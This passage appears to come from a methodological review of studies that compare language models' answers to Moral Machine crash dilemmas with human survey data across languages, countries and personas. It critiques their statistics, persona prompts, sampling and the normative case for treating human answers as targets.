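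In the first experiment, the prompts explicitly described the institutional problem, such as an informal payment to a government official. Ratings of these dilemmas varied no more between languages than ratings of private dilemmas, such as deceiving a friend. A second experiment added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear. Ratings of these versions varied more between languages than ratings of the private dilemmas (p = 0.007).

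Powdthavee suggests that words such as "bribe" trigger the same trained response in every language, while vague wording lets differences between languages show. The evidence for this is weak. The main planned comparison, between vague and explicit wording, was not significant (p = 0.086). Across all nine languages, differences in ratings did not correlate significantly with differences in the quality of institutions (0.16). The correlation became significant without Chinese (0.52), but Powdthavee decided to exclude it after seeing the data. The study also didn't compare models before and after safety training. Vague dilemmas may simply leave more room for any influence, including small differences in translation.

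One result fits the explanation that training is uneven across languages. In the first experiment, DeepSeek rated the institutional scenarios at 2.36 on average in Chinese, compared with 2.84 for four Western models. In English the gap was about half as large (2.71 compared with 2.94). Powdthavee attributes the larger gap in Chinese to political content moderation in that language.

Moral Machine scenarios rarely involve institutions and state almost everything explicitly. The exception is whether pedestrians obey the signal. A new study could compare a phrase such as "flouting the law" with a plain mention of a red light. If Powdthavee is right, the plain wording should make preferences vary more between languages.

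### A design for crash dilemmas

A decisive study could start with English and Japanese, because Americans and Japanese people differ clearly in how strongly they prefer to save more lives. The model would judge the same scenarios in both languages under three conditions: reasoning in English, reasoning in Japanese, and answering without reasoning first. The instruction should specify the reasoning language without assigning a persona, and the researcher should check which language the model reasoned in.

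Further tests would address the other explanations:

- **Translation.** Have an independent translator put the Japanese scenarios back into English, and run those too. If the model's answers match its answers to the original English, the translation is probably not the cause. A native speaker should also read the Japanese, since a translator may correct a mistake without noticing.
- **Understanding.** See whether the difference shrinks among scenarios for which the model can correctly state, in both languages, who dies.
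- **Safety training.** With an open model, repeat the test after suppressing its tendency to refuse, as Jin and colleagues did, and see whether the difference between languages shrinks.
- **Random variation.** Run a subset of the prompts ten times at the default temperature, and reword some of them within each language. A difference between languages means little if two English wordings differ as much.

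The study would need more scenarios than MultiTP has. When two sets of answers each cover *n* independent scenarios for a factor, chance alone can make their sparing rates differ by up to about 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). With MultiTP's roughly 77 scenarios per factor, that is 16 percentage points, more than the 11-point difference between Americans and Japanese people in sparing the larger group. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 800 scenarios per factor, though somewhat fewer should be enough if both languages use the same scenarios.

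With six factors and six combinations of language and reasoning condition, that makes 28,800 answers per model before any repeats. If the model saved the larger group less often in Japanese, as Japanese people do, and the difference remained when it answered immediately and passed the other checks, cultural learning would be the most likely explanation. Adding Spanish would make the test stricter, because the model would also have to shift in a different direction, towards the stronger preferences for saving women and the young in Southern countries.

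## Naming the country or giving the model a persona

A prompt in Spanish could come from someone in Spain, Mexico or Argentina, so researchers who vary only the language have to assume which country the speaker is from. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which compares models' opinions with survey data, treats a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane. That assumption is reasonable for Danish, since most of its speakers live in Denmark, but not for English, Spanish or Arabic. Researchers have therefore begun to name the country in the prompt or tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person.

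Naming a country or giving the model a persona changes its answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, but the change often has little to do with the people the prompt describes. In the most thorough test so far, personas built from a country's survey data brought models' answers closer to those of its people. The researchers also tried using another country's personas with two models, and for one of them these worked almost as well.

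### Separating the country from the language

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the influence of language from that of a stated country by asking for answers in English and in the local language, with and without naming the country. When the prompts in both languages named the country, Claude's answers were more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini appeared to treat the local language as a sign of a culture that values autonomy. Another model's answers followed the stated country regardless of the language. Changing only the language would therefore have led to different conclusions about culture for each model.

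*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) paired each of four societies with each of four survey languages. Prompts in languages other than English sometimes led the models to estimate larger differences between the societies, but these estimates were not consistently more accurate. In a larger test with 16 societies, every model still underestimated the differences measured by the survey.

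The way a researcher introduces the country also affects the answers. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. They told the model that the user came from a country, told it to play a person from there, or asked it to predict how people there would answer. Stating the country often changed the answers substantially, but didn't always bring them closer to the answers of people who live there. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models.

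For crash dilemmas, this suggests asking the model what most people in Japan would choose instead of telling it to be Japanese. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate people, tells the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website and groups the human answers by country. Such a prompt may lead the model to recall the experiment's published results, so it tests what the model knows about people rather than which choice it would make itself.

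### Fourteen personas

In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave three models 10,000 English scenarios generated with Takemoto's method. They used seven pairs of opposed personas: older and younger, more and less educated, male and female, higher and lower income, conservative and progressive, very religious and not religious, and Western and Eastern. The Western and Eastern personas each drew on ten nationalities, such as American and German for the West and Japanese and Saudi for the East.

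Each prompt began with a short description, such as "You are a conservative person", followed by "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." This is an odd instruction for a study of values, because it covers only the persona's knowledge and abilities.

Kim and colleagues compared each persona's nine AMCEs with those of the matching human group. The table shows some of the distances. Choosing by coin flip would give a distance of about 1.11 from the world average. The results for Llama 2 deserve little weight, for the reason shown in the last column.

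| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2's valid response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 93% |
| Older | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.28 | 68% |
| Younger | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.32 | 42% |
| Conservative | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 7% |
| Progressive | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.26 | 36% |
| Western | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Eastern | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 33% |

With a conservative persona, Llama 2 answered only about 720 of the 10,000 scenarios, so the worst-case range covers almost every possible AMCE. GPT-4o gave a valid answer at least 90 percent of the time with every persona, and GPT-3.5 at least 79 percent.

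Thirteen of the 14 personas brought GPT-3.5's choices closer to people's than they were without a persona, but only six did so for GPT-4o. Part of any change may come from using different groups of people, because the score without a persona compares the model with all participants, while each persona score compares it with a subgroup.

That also makes the results for culture hard to interpret. Both GPT models were closer to Eastern people when playing an Eastern persona than to Western people when playing a Western one. But people in the Eastern cluster have weaker preferences on age and status, so a model with weak preferences would be closer to them whatever persona it played. To show that the models adapted, Kim and colleagues would have needed to compare the Western persona with Eastern people and the Eastern persona with Western people. They also weighted the human averages by number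 of responses, which lets the countries with the most responses dominate each group.

### The effect of a political label

Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between the two personas in each pair, using the same Euclidean formula over nine AMCEs. For GPT-4o, the conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, well above its distances for the other pairs. The two personas would differ by 24 percentage points in how often they spared a group if the whole distance came from one factor, or by 8 points on each factor if it were spread evenly over all nine.

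Much of the difference between GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas was in social status. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, and the progressive persona favoured people of lower status. Human conservatives and progressives hardly differed in the Moral Machine data, where the largest differences were between age groups and between men and women.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model exaggerates political identity, giving stereotypically conservative or progressive answers. The comparison with people may overstate this slightly. Moral Machine visitors placed themselves on a sliding scale, many of them near the middle, so the human groups may hold milder views than the label "conservative" alone implies. Still, milder views alone seem unlikely to explain why the preference for status reverses in the model but barely differs between the human groups.

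Personas also affect models in ways unrelated to their content. In GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, most personas shifted preferences towards saving pedestrians, fit people, people of high status, men, pets and the elderly. If a rich persona and a poor one both make a model more willing to save pets, the added instruction is a more likely cause than the persona's income.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) tested, on other tasks, whether adding irrelevant text to the prompt also changes a model's answers. Demographic descriptions had more systematic effects overall, but irrelevant text sometimes caused larger changes. A study of personas in crash dilemmas therefore needs a comparison prompt of similar length with no relevant information about the person.

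Another possible cause is the imbalance Oh and Demberg found in scenarios made with Takemoto's code, where choosing "Case 1" usually saved the larger group. If a persona made the model choose "Case 1" more often, the change would look like a stronger preference for saving more lives.

### Four personas per country

In a paper NeurIPS accepted in 2026, Dao-Sy and colleagues started from the finding that a single persona moves a model too far. Their method, DISCA, polls four personas for each country: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult, and one for the population as a whole.

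The descriptions come from the World Values Survey. For each age group, Dao-Sy and colleagues averaged the answers on ten subjects, including religion, trust in strangers, national pride, gender roles and tolerance. They turned each average into one of four fixed phrases. For example, the young American is described as "moderately religious" and as having "a guarded attitude toward strangers". The prompt is written in the country's language and ends with an instruction to weigh moral dilemmas according to these values.

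DISCA reads the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, averaged over both orders. It does so once without a persona, which gives *g*₀, and once with each persona. Let *ḡ* be the average of the four personas' gaps. The method's starting point, which Dao-Sy and colleagues call the anchor, lies between the two:

anchor = *w* × *ḡ* + (1 − *w*) × *g*₀.

For the two models with full records, *w* was typically between 0.65 and 0.71, so the anchor lay about two thirds of the way from the model's own answer to the personas' average.

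The reason for not moving all the way is that personas may disagree. Suppose each persona's gap is the country's true gap plus random noise with variance *v*, and *D* is the distance from the model's own gap to the true one. The best share of the correction to apply is then

*D*²/(*D*² + *v*/4).

If *D* and *v* are both 1, this is 80 percent, and it falls to 50 percent if *v* rises to 4. Nobody knows *D* in advance, so DISCA cannot use the formula directly and instead uses a search meant to behave similarly.

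The search tries 64 random adjustments to the personas' average. It rates an adjustment higher if the result is closer to the personas' gaps than *g*₀ was, and counts a move away from a persona more than twice as heavily as an equal move towards it. A weighted average of the 64 gives one suggested adjustment, *x*₁, and a second search with new random draws gives another, *x*₂. DISCA then adds the following refinement to the anchor:

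refinement = e^(−(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/0.04) × (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2.

The exponential factor shrinks the refinement as the difference between the two searches grows. The method keeps 78 percent of the refinement when they differ by 0.1 and about 11 percent when they differ by 0.3.

The last step pools the scenarios for a country. Let *s* be the anchor plus the refinement. DISCA keeps a running average *d*, which after every scenario becomes 0.9*d* + 0.1*s*. The first 50 scenarios do not use it. From then on, the final gap is

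*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *s*, where *a* = 1 − e^(−(*t* − 50)/100)

and *t* is the number of scenarios already judged. By the last of the 310 scenarios, the running average makes up about 93 percent of the result.

In a made-up example, a model without a persona has a gap of 1.0 in favour of a younger group, and the four personas have gaps of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. On DISCA's scale, the model alone would save the younger group 88 percent of the time. With *w* = 0.65 and no refinement, the gap falls to 0.61 and the rate to 77 percent. If this is the last scenario and the running average is 0.1, the final gap is 0.14 and the rate 57 percent, because by then the answer depends much more on the earlier scenarios than on this one.

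### Results for 20 countries

DISCA lowered the average MIS of all seven models that Dao-Sy and colleagues tested. The reduction was between 10 and 24 percent for six of them and 3 percent for the smallest, Gemma-4-E2B. The team then recalculated the results with parts of the method switched off, which required no new answers from the models:

| Model | Unmodified | Personas' average only | Personas' average and running average | Full DISCA | Countries improved by full DISCA |
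|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.849 | 0.794 | 0.643 | 0.668 | 20 of 20 |
| Magistral Small | 0.403 | 0.330 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 16 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.344 | 0.346 | 18 of 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.575 | 0.564 | 0.465 | 0.466 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.453 | 0.373 | 0.338 | 0.362 | 17 of 20 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.638 | 0.649 | 0.562 | 0.571 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 14 of 20 |

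The results varied widely between countries, which the averages don't show. Phi-4's MIS fell by about half for the United States, from 0.497 to 0.243, and for Japan, from 0.395 to 0.195. For Iran it rose from 0.397 to 0.530, and Iran's score also worsened with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. The United States and Japan were among the five countries on which the team had tuned the method's settings, so their results are not a fully independent test of the method.

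Most of the gain comes from the personas and the running average. Using only the personas' average improved five of the seven models, and adding the running average matched or beat full DISCA for six. Magistral, however, got its best result, 0.302, from DISCA without the running average.

The search and its gate do not improve the average result. When Dao-Sy and colleagues removed the refinement, MIS improved slightly for all seven models, by at most 0.004. Removing only the gate made the scores slightly worse, so the gate limits the harm the search does. In the two models with full records, the refinement was typically 1 percent or less of the personas' average gap. A researcher using the method could leave the refinement out.

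The running average is harder to evaluate. It mixes all six factors, so it pulls a country's six sparing rates towards one another, and MIS favours moderate answers. A model can therefore get a low MIS without any knowledge of a country, as the invented model did by sparing the favoured group 69 percent of the time on every factor. Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that the running average depends on the order of the scenarios and that its benefit would disappear in a service that handles one question at a time.

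DISCA was compared with simpler prompts on Phi-4. Adding a paragraph about the country's values, taken from the same survey, barely changed MIS, which was 0.452 with the paragraph and 0.454 without it. Averaging the answers of six demographic personas that contained no survey results lowered MIS to 0.364, close to DISCA's 0.346. Those personas had long descriptions, and with one-sentence descriptions MIS was 0.460. The amount of text and the averaging seem to have mattered more than the survey data.

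### The wrong country's profile

To test whether DISCA uses what it is told about a country, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave it the survey profile of another one. They did this for all 20 countries, first with a random country's profile and then with the profile most different from the right one. The table gives the average MIS:

| Model | Right country | Random country | Most different country |
|---|---|---|---|
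| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.359 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.395 | 0.412 | 0.416 |

The wrong profile made the smaller model's results worse by 0.001 to 0.003, which could easily be chance. DISCA had improved this model by 0.07 to 0.09, depending on which run of the unmodified model is the baseline. At least 95 percent of the gain therefore remained when the personas described the wrong people.

The larger model's score depended more on which profile it was given. The wrong profile worsened the score by about 0.02 compared with the right one, which is roughly a quarter of the right profile's gain over the separate run of the unmodified model. The gain was only 0.008 over the no-profile run recorded together with the personas, so by that comparison the wrong profile gave a worse score than no profile. Even for this model, the right profile gave a better score than the wrong one in only 10 to 12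 of the 20 countries.

Dao-Sy and colleagues also ran a reassignment test like the one suggested earlier for prompt languages. They compared each country's DISCA answers with the human scores of a randomly chosen other country, and repeated this 1,000 times. About three quarters or more of the random pairings had an MIS as low as the true pairing's or lower (p-values between about 0.75 and 1.00). If the answers were specific to each country, almost all the random pairings should have had a higher MIS than the true one. The unmodified models gave similar results.

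The simplest interpretation is that the method mostly makes a model's answers more like those of people in general. That is still useful, since people in all 20 countries share the main preferences, but it does not justify calling the result adaptation to Vietnam or Ethiopia.

The profiles may also contain too little relevant information. Eight of the ten phrases are identical in all four American personas, which differ only in national pride and in how strictly they judge contested moral acts. None of the ten phrases concerns whether to save the young over the old or a larger group over a smaller one. A model would have to infer from a Japanese person's religiosity and trust in strangers that Japan has an unusually weak preference for saving the larger group, which few human readers could do.

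The personas do convey the country in other tasks. In one test, the model wrote short passages with and without personas, using prompts that did not name a country, and DISCA chose among the passages. Across 288 prompts, the chosen passages mentioned 47 things typical of the right country, such as local foods, compared with 8 for the unmodified model. The models evidently associate the personas with the right country, but this does not produce the right preferences in a crash.

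*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found a similar limit with survey questions about values. Prompting models in Chinese and telling them "You are a Chinese national" moved their answers in the expected direction, but the answers mostly remained closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people.

A new study can find out what its country prompts contribute by running the same scenarios with several versions:

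- the country's name without any description of its values
- the description without the name
- the name and description of a different country
- an irrelevant text of the same length

If all four help about as much as the full prompt, the country is not the cause of the improvement. If the name alone works as well as the full description, the model is relying on what it already associates with the country, and the survey data are unnecessary. The prompts being compared should all be in the same language, because a Japanese prompt may identify Japan even without naming it.

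### Whom a robot should help first

Ng and Kasneci tested whether models adapt to a country when they control a robot that cannot help everyone at once. They wrote nine scenarios, covering number, age and status in each of three settings: care, education and public services. In one, a hotel robot in a smoke-filled building can clear a path for three wheelchair users or for one. In another, a companion robot can calm either an autistic child or a grandparent with dementia before it shuts down for the night. Anyone the robot doesn't help suffers serious but nonfatal harm.

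The study paired the United States with English, China with Chinese, Japan with Japanese and Mexico with Spanish. Four models judged each scenario 100 times in every language with four kinds of prompt, making 57,600 decisions in total. The first prompt gave only the scenario. The second also named the country and told the robot to reflect local values. The third added an instruction to reason step by step, and the fourth added examples of what people in the country tend to prioritise.

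Ng and Kasneci then checked whether the models favoured a group more often in countries where people favour it more strongly. The four countries form six pairs, and each pair scores 1 if the model puts the two countries in the same order as the human data, −1 if it reverses them and 0 if it ranks them equally. The average, called Kendall's tau, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the model's preferences don't follow the differences between countries.

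| Prompt | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Scenario only | 0.05 |
| With the country and its values mentioned | 0.05 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | −0.08 |
| With examples of local tendencies | 0.32 |

Naming the country made no difference on average, and it made GPT-4o worse. Only the examples clearly helped, but the researchers had written them to match each country's Moral Machine scores, so the examples partly revealed the answers. With the examples, the share of answers that followed the human order rose from 31 to 81 percent for status and from 33 to 63 percent for age, but fell from 46 to 25 percent for number.

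The models' preference for helping more people varied least between countries. In 48 percent of the cases testing this preference, the models gave the same result for all four countries, and GPT-4o did so in 83 percent. Identical results were more common when the scenario involved physical danger, with 23 percent in the dementia care scenario and 69 percent in the hotel fire.

Mistral Large followed the human order best, with a tau of 0.32 over all prompts, while the other three models were between −0.05 and 0.07. Mistral Large did especially well on age. GPT-4o was inconsistent on status, often helping a homeless patient before a chief executive but a celebrity before an ordinary traveller. Each combination of factor and setting had only one scenario, so it is impossible to tell whether the setting or some detail of the story caused the inconsistency.

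Ng and Kasneci conclude that the models were nearly twice as well calibrated for the two Western languages as for Chinese and Japanese, but this result depends on how they define calibration. They count a country's answers as calibrated only if the model orders the countries correctly and also helps the generally favoured group at least half the time. People in China and Japan have the weakest preferences of the four countries on all three factors, so a model that correctly helps the favoured group less often for them is more likely to fall below half. The Western advantage disappears if every case with the right order is counted, which gives 44 percent for Japan, 40 for Mexico, 39 for the United States and 37 for China.

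Another weakness is that option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status. Ng and Kasneci tested for bias by subtracting 5 or 10 percentage points from every rate, but this can hardly change which country has the higher rate. Swapping the options would have tested for it properly, since a model may favour the first option more in one language than in another.

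### Rank without strength

The country scores in this study are rescaled scores from the Moral Machine's results site, which run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. The rescaling keeps the countries' order and relative spacing on each factor, but the scores no longer show how strong a preference is. Japan's score of 0 for saving more lives means only that 116 other countries have a stronger preference. A score of 0.5 marks the midpoint between the weakest and strongest preferences, not indifference. Ng and Kasneci call it the median, but the midpoint is not necessarily the median.

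If the AMCEs for one factor ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52 across the world, the lowest country would still get 0 and the highest 1, although people in the two countries would make almost identical choices. The scores also cannot show which of two preferences is stronger within a country, because each factor has its own scale. The American scores of 0.68 for number and 0.63 for age, for example, cannot be compared with each other.

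The scale also depends on which countries it includes. The site leaves out 13 of the 130 countries in the open data, apparently including Guernsey and Réunion, which have the strongest preferences for the young. Using all 130 changes the four countries' age scores by up to 0.12 but doesn't change their order.

Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the countries, so the rescaling does not invalidate the main result. But the test cannot show whether a model's preferences are too strong or too weak, and it counts a tiny difference between countries the same as a large one. After rescaling, China and Japan are 0.06 apart for status, and Mexico and the United States are 0.05 apart for age. With 100 answers per country, chance can separate two equal rates by up to about 14 percentage points, so a model could easily score lower for reversing two countries whose people barely differ.

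## Whether the human answers are a good target

Any measure of a model's distance from humans treats the Moral Machine scores as the right answers. This assumes that the scores describe what people in a country think and that a model should agree with them. The first assumption holds fairly well for the broad pattern of preferences, but less well for single countries and for social status. The second is a moral claim, and there can be good reasons for a model to differ from the average.

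### Who answered

The site has demographic information on about 586,000 visitors. Only 27 percent of them were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues argue that the sample is close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" that is interested in driverless cars and will probably buy them first. That defence is reasonable for a car maker but weaker for language models, since people use them for many things besides cars.

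The world average also gives more weight to the countries that sent the most visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues consider two alternatives. Weighting countries equally would make Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting them by population would give China and India the most influence. They regard all three methods as justifiable and open to criticism. The choice of weights can therefore change a model's distance from "humans" even if its answers stay the same, so the distance is worth computing with more than one set of weights.

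Chance is also a problem for the smallest countries. The smallest national sample has 101 people. If each of them completed one session, the country's score for age, which is the share of young groups saved, rests on 202 scenarios, and chance alone can move it about 6 percentage points in either direction. For comparison, Americans and Japanese people differ by only 11 points in how often they save the larger group.

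### Reweighting the American sample

Awad and colleagues tested how much the make-up of the sample matters by comparing American visitors with census data. They divided both into 300 groups by age, gender, income and education, and gave more weight to visitors from groups that were underrepresented in the sample. If a group made up 3 percent of the population but only 1 percent of the visitors, each of its answers would count three times. Twenty groups had no visitors, but they account for less than 4 percent of the census data.

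The five strongest preferences kept their order and hardly changed in size. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is reassuring, but the analysis assumes that a woman of 60 who plays the online game thinks like other women of 60. The team also points out that the other 129 countries would each need the same analysis.

By a rough calculation, the shortage of women matters little. In the author manuscript, Awad and colleagues report that men are less inclined than women to save female characters, by 0.06. The manuscript calls this "0.06 percentage point", but in a regression on a yes-or-no choice it should mean 6 points. Raising the share of women from 30 to 50 percent would then change the overall rate by 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points.

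The reweighting left out religion, which could matter more. People one standard deviation more religious than average saved humans over pets about 9 points more often and lawful pedestrians about 8 points less often. If a country's visitors are that much less religious than its population, those two scores could be off by nearly the gap between the American and Japanese rates for saving more lives.

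### Trolley cases in 42 countries

A second set of answers offers a partial check on the differences between countries. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed a separate part of the Moral Machine site, where 70,000 people judged three older versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people:

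- **Switch:** a man can divert the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person.
- **Loop:** the side track leads back to the five, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person.
- **Footbridge:** the man can stop the boxcar only by pushing a large person off a bridge into its path.

Averaged over countries, 81 percent of people approved of the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country, but the level of approval varied a great deal. The crash dilemmas show a similar pattern, in which countries share the direction of a preference but differ in its strength.

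Americans approved of sacrifice much more often than people in China or Japan, which fits Americans' stronger preference for saving more lives in crashes. Comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West, because the United States is among the Western countries most likely to approve of sacrifice, while China and Japan are among the Eastern countries least likely to. A study that prompts a model in English and Japanese therefore has a good chance of detecting a cultural shift, but its result may not apply to other pairs of languages.

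Both datasets come from the same website, so their agreement cannot rule out a bias in who visits it. Of the roughly 20,000 people who described themselves in the trolley study, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had a college education. They also leaned left and secular, averaging 25 on a religiosity scale from 0 to 100. An earlier survey that Awad and colleagues cite is more useful here because it used random samples of 1,000 people. It too found that Chinese participants approved of sacrifice less often than Russians or Americans in all three cases.

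Some of the variation may reflect what people are willing to say. Across 23 countries, approval of sacrifice was higher where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. People who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which is a bigger risk for those who cannot easily replace lost friends. Awad and colleagues think this pressure might stop people from saying what they believe or might change their beliefs. If it only stops them from saying it, a model that matched their answers would reproduce their caution rather than their moral views.

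The answers are also getting old, since the crash data end in December 2017. Awad and colleagues expected that opinions might change once driverless cars had killed identifiable people, and they cite research showing that approval of sacrifice in cases like Footbridge has risen over recent decades. A difference between a 2026 model and the human scores could partly reflect changes in human opinion since 2017, and finding out would require a new survey.

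### When people can choose equal treatment

Moral Machine visitors had to pick one of two groups, so they couldn't say that gender or status should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what people choose when they have that option. They asked 2,352 people, in roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain, how to program self-driving cars. Each of the eight questions covered one Moral Machine factor, and only species was left out. About half of the participants had to choose between two groups. The rest could also choose a third option, such as to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

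When forced to choose, 87.7 percent of respondents saved women over men. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9 percent chose it for men and women, and about 80 percent chose it for children and the elderly. It was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives.

In a further study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car considered only structural features, such as how many people would die and whether it had to swerve. The other also considered personal features, such as age, gender and status. Almost 90 percent chose the first car.

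The forced answers may also affect how language models' scores should be read. Bigman and Gray write that these answers closely match the Moral Machine's. Both sets favour the same groups, but Moral Machine visitors saved women in only about 55 percent of cases, compared with 87.7 percent in the forced answers. This is probably because Moral Machine scenarios also involve traffic signals, passengers and swerving, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone.

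MultiTP's prompts, like Bigman and Gray's questions, vary one factor at a time. Llama 3.1 70B saved women in 85 percent of these scenarios, which is far above the Moral Machine's 55 percent but close to Bigman and Gray's 87.7 percent. Part of the model's apparent misalignment may come from comparing its answers to simple questions with human answers to complicated ones. Bigman and Gray asked for a general rule and covered only two countries, so their figures cannot replace the Moral Machine scores, but they do show that short prompts need their own human baseline.

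### The Moral Machine team's reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the third option is worded without any mention of killing, while the other two mention it. They suggest that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would choose it.

Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans. In this wording, the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but equality was still chosen by 92.6 percent for gender, 88.8 percent for fitness and 84.7 percent for status. The only substantial exception was the question about obeying the law, where 53.1 percent preferred to save the law-abiding.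 So the wording matters, but it does not explain most of the result.

The reply also argues that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided based on something else in the scenario. If millions had done this, age would have ranked near the bottom of the nine factors instead of near the top. This is a fair point, but it assumes that visitors followed a rule, and many may have just reacted to each picture.

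The team's best evidence comes from sliders that visitors could adjust after their 13 scenarios. One slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant that age should not count. More than 99 percent of the people who saw the sliders (585,531 people) moved at least one. The skewed distributions suggest that most visitors did not choose equality between humans and pets, larger and smaller groups, the young and the old, or lawful and unlawful pedestrians. For gender, fitness, passengers and swerving, the midpoint was the most common choice, which is consistent with the weak preferences in the scenario answers.

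The exception was social status, where visitors had favoured people of higher status in their clicks but most often chose equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the clicks may reflect an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on.

Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own clicks, which may have pulled the final answers towards those clicks. This makes the result for status more convincing, because people had to move the slider to reach equality. It weakens the result for age, where the two teams disagree most.

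Status is therefore the least suitable of the six character factors as a target for a study of language models. A model that treats executives and homeless people alike differs from the visitors' clicks but agrees with what the same visitors said they wanted. The case for matching human answers on species and number is much better, because those answers pointed the same way under every method that covered these two factors.

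Researchers could also give models the third option and compare the results with Bigman and Gray's public data. A model that refuses to choose between a man and a woman currently counts as giving no valid answer, although nearly everyone in the first study would have agreed with it. The option needs careful wording, since Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways. For example, a car that flips a coin treats two groups equally, but so does one that always stays on course. Paulo and Bigman propose asking about impartiality instead.

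### Objections to using the answers for policy

Even a perfect survey would not show that a car or a model should follow its results. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that act on it, and a researcher would hardly count a model as misaligned for lacking it.

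Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) object in a letter to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. *The Immoral Machine* (2019) attacks the idea of finding out the public's moral preferences and programming cars to match, and accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about the cars, morality and the law.

According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Moral Machine was meant to describe what people believe, but it inspired systems that make decisions by combining people's preferences, in effect by public vote. The philosopher Hubert Etienne argues that the experiment's methods are not sound enough to support such systems. The abstract of Etienne's talk, in the University of Oxford's *When AI ethics goes astray*, describes the theories behind these systems as a great danger for democracies.

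These objections are aimed at people who would turn the human answers directly into rules. Measuring how far a model's answers are from human ones does not do that by itself, but training a model to reduce the distance starts to, as does ranking the closest model as the most ethical.

Another objection is that the scenarios leave out uncertainty. In every one, the car knows exactly who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. In The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?*, Lazar and Klein give the example of weighing a 10 percent risk to a child against a 50 percent risk to a pensioner.

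The age scenarios cannot settle such a case. Suppose someone gives a child's life *k* times the weight of a pensioner's. When one of the two is certain to die, this person saves the child if *k* is greater than 1. With the risks in the example, protecting the child makes sense only if *k* is greater than 5, because 0.1 × *k* has to be greater than 0.5. The age scenarios always put equal numbers on both sides and never vary the risk, so they show which group people favour but not by how much. A model could match the human score for age and still weigh risks in a way that few people would accept.

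### A model that follows the German rules

In 2017, a German ethics commission on automated driving proposed rules for unavoidable crashes. As Awad and colleagues describe them, rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

Moral Machine responses suggest that the public agrees with rule 7 but not with the ban on considering age. We can work out how a model that obeyed both rules would score. Suppose it always saves humans over pets, always saves the larger group (which rule 9 leaves open), and chooses at random when two groups differ only in a personal feature.

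| Factor | People's sparing rate | Rule-following model | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| Number | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| Age | 0.745 | 0.50 | 0.060 |
| Status | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.023 |
| Fitness | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Total | | | about 0.175 |

Its misalignment score is the square root of the total, 0.42. Ignoring age, status, fitness and gender raises its score, although the rules require it to ignore them. A model with a perfect score of zero would break rule 9 on all four.

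However, ignoring status and gender accounts for only about a seventh of the rule-following model's total misalignment, compared with a third for age. Nearly half comes from species and number, where the model sides with the majority every time instead of 80 percent of the time. It would still beat the best of the 19 models that Jin and colleagues tested, which scored 0.55. Respect for equal treatment therefore can't explain most of the misalignment in published results.

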